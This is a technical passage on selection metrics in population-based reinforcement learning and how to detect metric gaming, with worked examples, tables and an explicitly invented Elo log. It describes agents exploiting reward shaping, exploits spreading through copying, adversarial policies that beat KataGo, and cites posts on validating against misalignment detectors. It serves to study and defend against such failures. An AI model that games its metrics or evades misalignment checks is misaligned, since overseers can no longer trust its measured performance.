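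Comparing workers after the same number of steps puts D first. This rule rewards workers that learn the most per step, regardless of how much computing they use. It suits a physical robot, where experience is scarce, but in a fast simulator it can favour settings that make the whole run slower.

At equal compute, E ranks first because it makes the most progress per hour. Xu and colleagues give each worker a clock that counts the time its job is active. A worker compares its score with the latest score each other worker had recorded by the same clock time. When it copies another worker, it keeps its own clock. Workers that start late can therefore compete fairly. Running time is a good measure of compute only if the workers have similar hardware, as they did in that experiment.

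The three rules give the same result if all workers start together and run at the same speed. None of them prevents short-sighted selection, since workers A and B had used the same number of steps and the same compute when A took the lead.

### When a longer interval is enough

The simplest remedy for a falling learning rate is to give every worker the same well-tested schedule and let selection tune other settings. If no such schedule exists, the next option is a longer interval between selection rounds, which needs no extra workers or evaluations, though it allows fewer rounds of selection. In Chebykin's two main image tasks, ordinary population-based training improved strongly when the number of rounds in a fixed budget rose from 3 to 10, then got worse at 30. The robot tasks showed no clear pattern.

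The best interval also depends on the task. With eight workers, Chebykin and colleagues found that the existing methods did best with intervals of 10 or 33 percent of the run on Humanoid, but 1 or 3.3 percent on Hopper. Longer runs may justify longer intervals. *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) reports a significant gain on Hopper from increasing the population, training time and interval together, although this doesn't isolate the interval's effect.

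Trying four intervals takes four full experiments. Chebykin and colleagues instead propose an iterated method that starts with an interval of 1 percent of the run, restarts when progress stalls, and doubles the interval at each restart. Keeping the interval constant gave substantially worse results. With only eight workers, the iterated method is more practical than dividing the population. FIRE PBT did worst of the methods they compared at that size, probably because its sub-populations were too small.

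Multiple-Frequencies PBT is a better fit for a long run with about 32 workers and no compute to spare for trying several intervals. Doulazmi and colleagues saw a large improvement on Humanoid when they increased the population from 16 to 32, and a much smaller one from 32 to 64. FIRE PBT makes most sense with at least 22 workers and evaluations that take little compute, on a task where lowering the learning rate too early is known to do lasting damage.

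## Choosing a metric and checking whether it is being gamed

Before training starts, a designer can avoid many of the failures described so far by working out how each candidate metric would respond to the changes workers can make. Other failures appear only during a run, and detecting them requires scores that selection does not use.

### A procedure

1. State the intended skill without naming a score. The statement should cover whom the agent will play with and against, on which maps or tasks, and what would count as failure. "Wins football matches" is too vague. "Helps a team of strangers win on unfamiliar pitches" already rules out testing the agent only with copies of itself on the training pitch.

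2. List everything that workers can change. In the systems described so far, this included learning rates, reward weights, discount factors, the filter that chose a worker's training tasks and the temperature at which a language model answered validation questions. Some changes are indirect. A worker whose rating rises may meet stronger opponents, for example.

3. Reject any metric that those changes can move while the agent's behaviour stays the same. To test this, freeze one trained network, vary each setting over its whole range and recompute the score. Apart from chance, the score should not move. This test catches rewards that workers can rescale.

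4. Check that scores are comparable and leave room to improve. Every worker should face the same tasks or equally strong opponents, after a comparable amount of training. Then score each worker several times. Suppose measured scores differ between workers with a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated scores of one worker with a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 25 and 16, so only 9/25, or 36 percent, of the measured variance reflects real differences. The exploit step would mostly be copying lucky workers.

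5. From the metrics that remain, choose the one closest to the intended skill. If two scores conflict and no weighting seems right, selection can keep them separate, as in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023), which extends the original method to several objectives.

6. Reserve some scores that selection never sees, and decide which ones before the run. At least one should come from a different source than the selection metric, since two sets of similar bots can share the same gaps. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, makes the general point that what one leaves out of training determines what one can still measure afterwards.

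*RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms, shows why the fourth step matters. When the starting algorithm was already close to the maximum score on a task, the full method and its five simplified versions all scored about the same, and their order was noise. Where there was room to improve, careful evaluation helped. The only simplified version that trailed the full method in all three families of algorithms was the one that judged candidates solely by the test that used the least compute.

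The table summarises the choice in step 5.

| Metric | When it fits | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training reward | all workers share one task and one reward | workers farm shaping terms or simulator flaws | reward rises but task success does not |
| Elo or win rate in the population | better players beat worse ones regardless of style | copies and cycles change the ranking | ratings spread while results against frozen opponents stall |
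| Nash averaging | cycles are strong and every pair can play many matches | many ties; small changes in results move ratings a lot | the order changes when the same workers play again |
| Frozen opponents | they are varied and workers beat them about half the time | saturation or overfitting | scores near 100 percent, or much lower against new opponents |
| Held-out tasks | the agent must cope with new maps or tasks | overfitting, or unrepresentative tasks | scores drop on fresh tasks |
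| Rate of improvement | good settings pay off late | sudden progress misleads it; it needs extra evaluations | fast improvers finish behind |
| Several scores kept separate | an average would hide serious failures | few workers are better on every score | copying almost stops |

### How hard selection pushes on a metric

Flaws in a selection metric are arguably less worrying than flaws in a training reward. Gradient training uses the reward to adjust every weight in the network, whereas the exploit step uses the metric only to rank workers, so the metric provides very little information about how to raise the score.

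In a favourable example from the Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, 10 percent of the available training methods produce an aligned AI, and a test correctly classifies 90 percent of aligned models and 90 percent of misaligned ones. If developers train a misaligned model to pass the test, it will probably just learn to pass. If they instead train 100 models without the test and discard those that fail, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones will pass, so half of the remaining models will be aligned.

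One can also calculate how far a single choice moves the outcome. Suppose n candidates are independent draws from one distribution and the highest score wins. Let u be the winner's percentile in that distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random candidate has density 1 at every u, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is the winner's average log ratio of these densities:

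D = E[ln n + (n − 1) ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the winner's average value of ln u is −1/n. For n = 30, this gives 3.40 − 0.97 ≈ 2.4 nats, or about 3.5 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound when there are finitely many possible outcomes. The bound is nearly exact if the same outcome rarely comes up twice among the n draws. With only two equally likely outcomes, the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, however many draws there are. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound in a different way.

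A small divergence limits how much one selection step can favor an exploit. If one candidate in 1,000 has an exploit, the best of 30 will have it at most 3 percent of the time, even if the exploit always wins. Gradient training has no such limit, because many small updates can build up an exploit that no initial worker had.

But the limit gives little protection if the exploit is common. If one candidate in ten has it, a group of 30 will include at least one such candidate 96 percent of the time. A divergence of 2.4 nats is enough for a trait found in one candidate in 11 to appear in every winner.

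Population-based training also repeats this choice many times. In each round of truncation selection, the top fifth of the population doubles its share, the bottom fifth disappears and the rest stay as they are. That is a divergence of 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.28 nats, much less than the 2.4 nats from taking the best of 30. But nine rounds add up to about the same amount, and 100 rounds could reach 28 nats if learning and mutation keep producing new differences. In principle, 28 nats could raise a trait's probability from one in a trillion to one.

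Because workers copy each other's weights, an exploit can spread further with each round. Suppose one worker in 30 finds an exploit that puts it at the top, and in each round the six lowest workers copy random members of the top six. If each round produces the expected number of copies, the number of workers with the exploit grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 14, 20, 26 and then all 30 in seven rounds. Gradient training continues between rounds and can refine the exploit in every copy.

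The candidates are also not independent after the first few rounds, since a whole population can descend from one initial worker, as in the runs that Jaderberg and colleagues traced. Close relatives differ less, so one round of selection can change the population less, as in the case with two outcomes. But if all the candidates share an exploit, ranking them cannot remove it. A comment on the Alignment Forum post raises a similar objection, that methods for aligning AI may well succeed or fail together. The post also acknowledges that real validation usually involves a smarter search than repeated random draws.

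The argument therefore holds for a score that designers use once to choose among independently trained agents, but not for one that guides hundreds of rounds of copying. A designer with one trustworthy but expensive test may do better to save it for the final choice of agent.

### Frozen anchors and past versions

The check that takes the least compute during a run is to have workers play anchor opponents, which stay frozen throughout, and saved versions of earlier leaders. The highest-rated worker and a low-rated one should both play them at regular intervals, so that the designer can see whether the gap in ratings matches a gap in results against these opponents. The designer should record the results against each opponent separately, because an average can hide a new weakness against one of them.

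Current agents should play saved versions of several different ages, not only the previous leader, because a population that cycles through strategies will beat its previous leader every time.

The following log is invented. Thirty workers play a two-player game without draws, and selection uses Elo. At each check, the leader and the lowest-rated worker each play 1,000 matches against ten anchors. The leader also plays 1,000 matches against each of two earlier leaders.

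| Check | Highest Elo | Lowest Elo | Leader v. anchors | Lowest-rated v. anchors | Leader v. leader one check earlier | Leader v. leader three checks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1260 | 1140 | 35% | 24% | – | – |
| 2 | 1290 | 1110 | 49% | 33% | 66% | – |
| 3 | 1320 | 1085 | 60% | 41% | 62% | – |
| 4 | 1360 | 1045 | 61% | 42% | 63% | 80% |
| 5 | 1400 | 1000 | 60% | 41% | 64% | 57% |
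| 6 | 1440 | 960 | 61% | 40% | 65% | 38% |

Results against the anchors have not improved since check 3, even though the highest Elo rises at every check and each leader beats the one before it. Someone who saw only the Elo and leader columns would think training was going well.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of each anchor result is about 1.5 percentage points. The anchors are not saturated either, because the leader still loses nearly 40 percent of its matches against them. The lowest-rated worker does about as well against the anchors at check 6 as at check 3, so the ratings did not spread because the weakest workers collapsed. At check 6, the anchor results correspond to a gap of about 150 Elo points between the leader and the lowest-rated worker, but their ratings differ by 480. Most of the rated gap therefore depends on which opponents they play within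 the population.

The last column indicates the cause. The leaders at checks 4, 5 and 6 beat their predecessors 63, 64 and 65 percent of the time, which corresponds to leads of about 92, 100 and 108 points. If these leads added up, the leader at check 6 would be 300 points above the leader at check 3 and would beat it 85 percent of the time. It wins only 38 percent of the time. The population has started to cycle. Each leader specialises in beating the current styles and forgets how to handle older ones.

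The designer should stop copying by Elo and return to the workers saved at check 3. The designer can then add past leaders to the pool of training opponents and select by win rate against a varied frozen pool, while holding back other opponents for later checks. If the leader at check 6 had won 85 percent of its matches against the leader at check 3, real progress that the anchors failed to measure would have been more likely, and the remedy would have been better anchors.

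### Opponents from a separate population

Anchors and past versions may all lack the same strategy. A second population, trained from different random seeds and never exchanging weights with the first, can supply opponents that the workers were not selected to beat. Several workers from each population should play, because a match between the two leaders tests only one pairing. If the workers' Elo ranking within their own population differs greatly from their ranking against the other population, their Elo ratings mostly reflect how well they play against their own population.

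In the Doom duels described earlier, a perfect record against scripted bots did not carry over to an opponent from another population. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) measured the drop against unfamiliar opponents more systematically in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark consists of 43 programs, mostly from old competitions, that play rock-paper-scissors 1,000 times in a row. A player earns 1 point for each win and loses 1 for each loss. An agent that trained against all 43 programs averaged about 220 points per match. When the researchers trained the agent against only 33 programs and tested it against the other 10, it averaged 120 to 130 points across 50 different splits.

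A separate population can still share a weakness with the first if both use similar training methods. Several Go programs shared a weakness that researchers found by training an opponent to look for weaknesses.

### Opponents trained to exploit the leader

The test described earlier for fighting-game agents, training a new opponent to beat a frozen agent, also works on the current leader of a run. This new opponent, the exploiter, should then also play ordinary opponents. If it beats them all, it may be a stronger player. If it beats the leader but loses to players that the leader beats, it has found a specific weakness in the leader.

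The rock-paper-scissors benchmark shows why average results cannot replace this test. For each program, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues report both its average return against the whole set and its loss to the program in the set that beats it most heavily.

| Player | Average return | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocainebot | 255 | 5 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
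| Biopic | 196 | 37 |
| Boom | 169 | 28 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |

PhasenBott has a higher average return than Biopic and Boom, but one opponent beats it by 112 points. Random play cannot be exploited (its 9-point worst loss comes from taking the largest of many noisy averages), but it never takes advantage of a weak opponent. An agent meant to win tournaments needs both a high average return and a small worst loss. The researchers suggest subtracting the worst loss from the average return, which puts PhasenBott behind Biopic and Boom.

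A change can raise an agent's average return while making it more exploitable. In one experiment, agents favoured moves that would have worked better in the past, and kept separate records for different recent histories. Defining those histories by the last two rounds instead of only the last one raised the agents' average return from 165 to 175, but it also raised their worst loss from 76 to 149. Selecting on average return would have favoured the more exploitable version.

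Finding each worker's worst loss within the population takes no extra games if every pair of workers has already played. To see how much this measure misses, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues also trained eight learning agents against each of 43 programs and took the best agent's result. On average, a program's worst loss to another program in the set was 75 percent as large as its loss to the best trained agent. A population of closely related workers would probably reveal less than these programs, which many different people wrote.

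KataGo, an open-source Go program, is the best-known example of a strong player with a large hidden weakness. It learns through self-play rather than population-based training, so it is evidence about ratings and exploitability, not about any particular selection metric. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen KataGo network, using about 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's own training. KataGo searches possible continuations before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

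The adversary's 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points, yet it loses to amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captures. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs. A human expert learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

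KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries. A new ring attack won 65 percent of games against the strongest network from December 2023 at 4,096 visits. It won 27 percent at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks as well. Another adversary then won 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits against a network from May 2024. That was the newest network tested, so these results do not show how exploitable later ones are.

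Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. With enough search, the final defender beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary that had never met the intermediate versions won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defence had helped, but judging the defender only by its results against past opponents would have overstated its robustness. A version with a new network design, built on a vision transformer, was also vulnerable, losing 78 percent of games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

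A designer who runs this check needs more than one exploiter. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, trained five agents by self-play for each test and attacked each with three separately trained adversaries. In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players tag each other with light beams, the agents trained for 25 million steps. The adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outscore them, but some agents were hard to beat and others were easy. The adversaries got worse on average after 20 million steps, so it is worth saving each adversary's best version instead of its last.

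The number of training steps an exploiter needs to beat an agent is also a useful measure, because it distinguishes between agents that any exploiter would eventually beat. By this measure, agents trained against 20 to 80 opponents were generally more robust than self-play agents, but training against n opponents took n + 1 times as much computing. The opponents did not copy one another, so the gain came from training against a group rather than from a selection metric.

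If an exploiter fails to beat an agent, that is only weak evidence that the agent is robust. In a simple pushing game, Czempin and Gleave found no successful attack until they added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. Training exploiters can also take a lot of computing. In the nine-round Go contest, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences, so it makes sense to test only a few leading agents, at intervals and before release. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less compute-intensive alternative called MADRID, which searches for game situations in which a fixed agent makes serious mistakes, without training an opponent.

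### Inspecting evolved reward weights

If selection can change workers' reward weights, the weights may show what the workers are learning to pursue, but they can mislead because small rewards for frequent events add up. In the earlier football example, a touch of the ball had a ninth of the weight of a goal, but touches brought in 4 of the agent's 4.45 points. The log should therefore record each term's contribution to the total as well as its weight.

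When a shaping term makes a large contribution, agents may be gaming it, so it is worth watching matches and checking whether more touches go together with better results. The same checks are worthwhile when a weight drifts to the edge of its permitted range.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, studied evolved rewards in two games where selfish players do badly as a group. In Cleanup, apples grow only if players leave the apple field to clean a polluted water source. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if players pick too many in one area. A small neural network converted the rewards of all five players into an extra reward for each. In Cleanup, one of the network's two final weights evolved to nearly zero, while in Harvest both became large with opposite signs. The researchers interpret this to mean that cooperation in Cleanup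 required only taking pleasure in others' rewards, but that Harvest also required a way to discourage overpicking.

The weights in the network's first layer took on fairly arbitrary positive values, which the researchers attribute to weak selection pressure. A designer could easily invent an explanation for them. Repeating the run, as the football project did, shows whether a weight moves consistently. A more direct test is to reset the weight to its original value, continue training from the same saved network, and compare the results with an unchanged copy's.

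### Changing only the metric

None of these checks shows whether another metric would have produced a better agent. That requires two runs that differ only in the score used to decide which agents copy which. A limited literature search found no experiment that did this with population-based training. Dalibard and Jaderberg selected on improvement instead of current score, but they also divided the population into groups. The Doom experiment changed the training opponents along with the metric, and the XLand experiment removed population-based training instead of changing its metric.

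The closest comparison comes from *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019), which searched for reward functions. Each search trained up to 1,000 simulated robots, each with different weights on the terms of its reward. One search chose rewards by a simple task objective, such as distance travelled or height reached, and another by the benchmark's standard return, which also includes terms such as a penalty for movement. The researchers then scored the winners on both measures, across four robot tasks and two learning algorithms.

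Selecting on the standard return gave the highest standard return in 13 of 16 conditions. But on Humanoid, the most complex task, the robots selected by distance went furthest with both algorithms. The two metrics gave comparable results on the other tasks, though the robots' behaviour could still differ. On the standing-up task, neither robot stood up, but the one selected on the standard return repeatedly jumped and fell, while the one selected on height rose steadily to just above kneeling. Each robot trained from scratch, so this experiment leaves out the copying step of population-based training, where a flawed metric can do the most harm.

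Wang, Hughes and colleagues used population-based training with 50 agents to compare two ways of selecting the extra reward. In the first, each agent had its own reward network, and selection used that agent's individual return. With random groups, this did no better than ordinary population-based training in Cleanup, where the group earned roughly nothing, and only moderately better in Harvest. In the second, all five players in a match shared one reward network, and selection used the group's total return. These agents learned to cooperate and did about as well as agents with a hand-designed reward. The metric probably mattered, but sharing the network might have too, because it gave every player in a match the same incentives. A version with shared networks and selection on individual return would have helped to separate the two effects.

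Before committing to a full second run, a designer can keep selecting with the current metric and record which workers the alternative metric would have copied at each exploit step. If the two metrics nearly always pick the same parents, a full comparison is unlikely to be worth the compute. If they often disagree, the designer can start two branches from the same saved population, with the same matchmaking rule, mutation rate and computing budget, and use a different metric to select in each. The designer should then test both branches against reserved opponents that were not used to calculate either metric.

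Each branch counts as one result, however many workers it contains, because the workers are related and have influenced one another's training. The comparison therefore needs several pairs of branches from independently trained populations. If the two metrics were equally good, the chance that the same one would win every pair is 1 in 16 for five pairs and 1 in 32 for six, so a conventional 5 percent test that counts only wins needs at least six pairs. Fewer may be enough if the designer also uses the size of the differences, and the differences are large and consistent.
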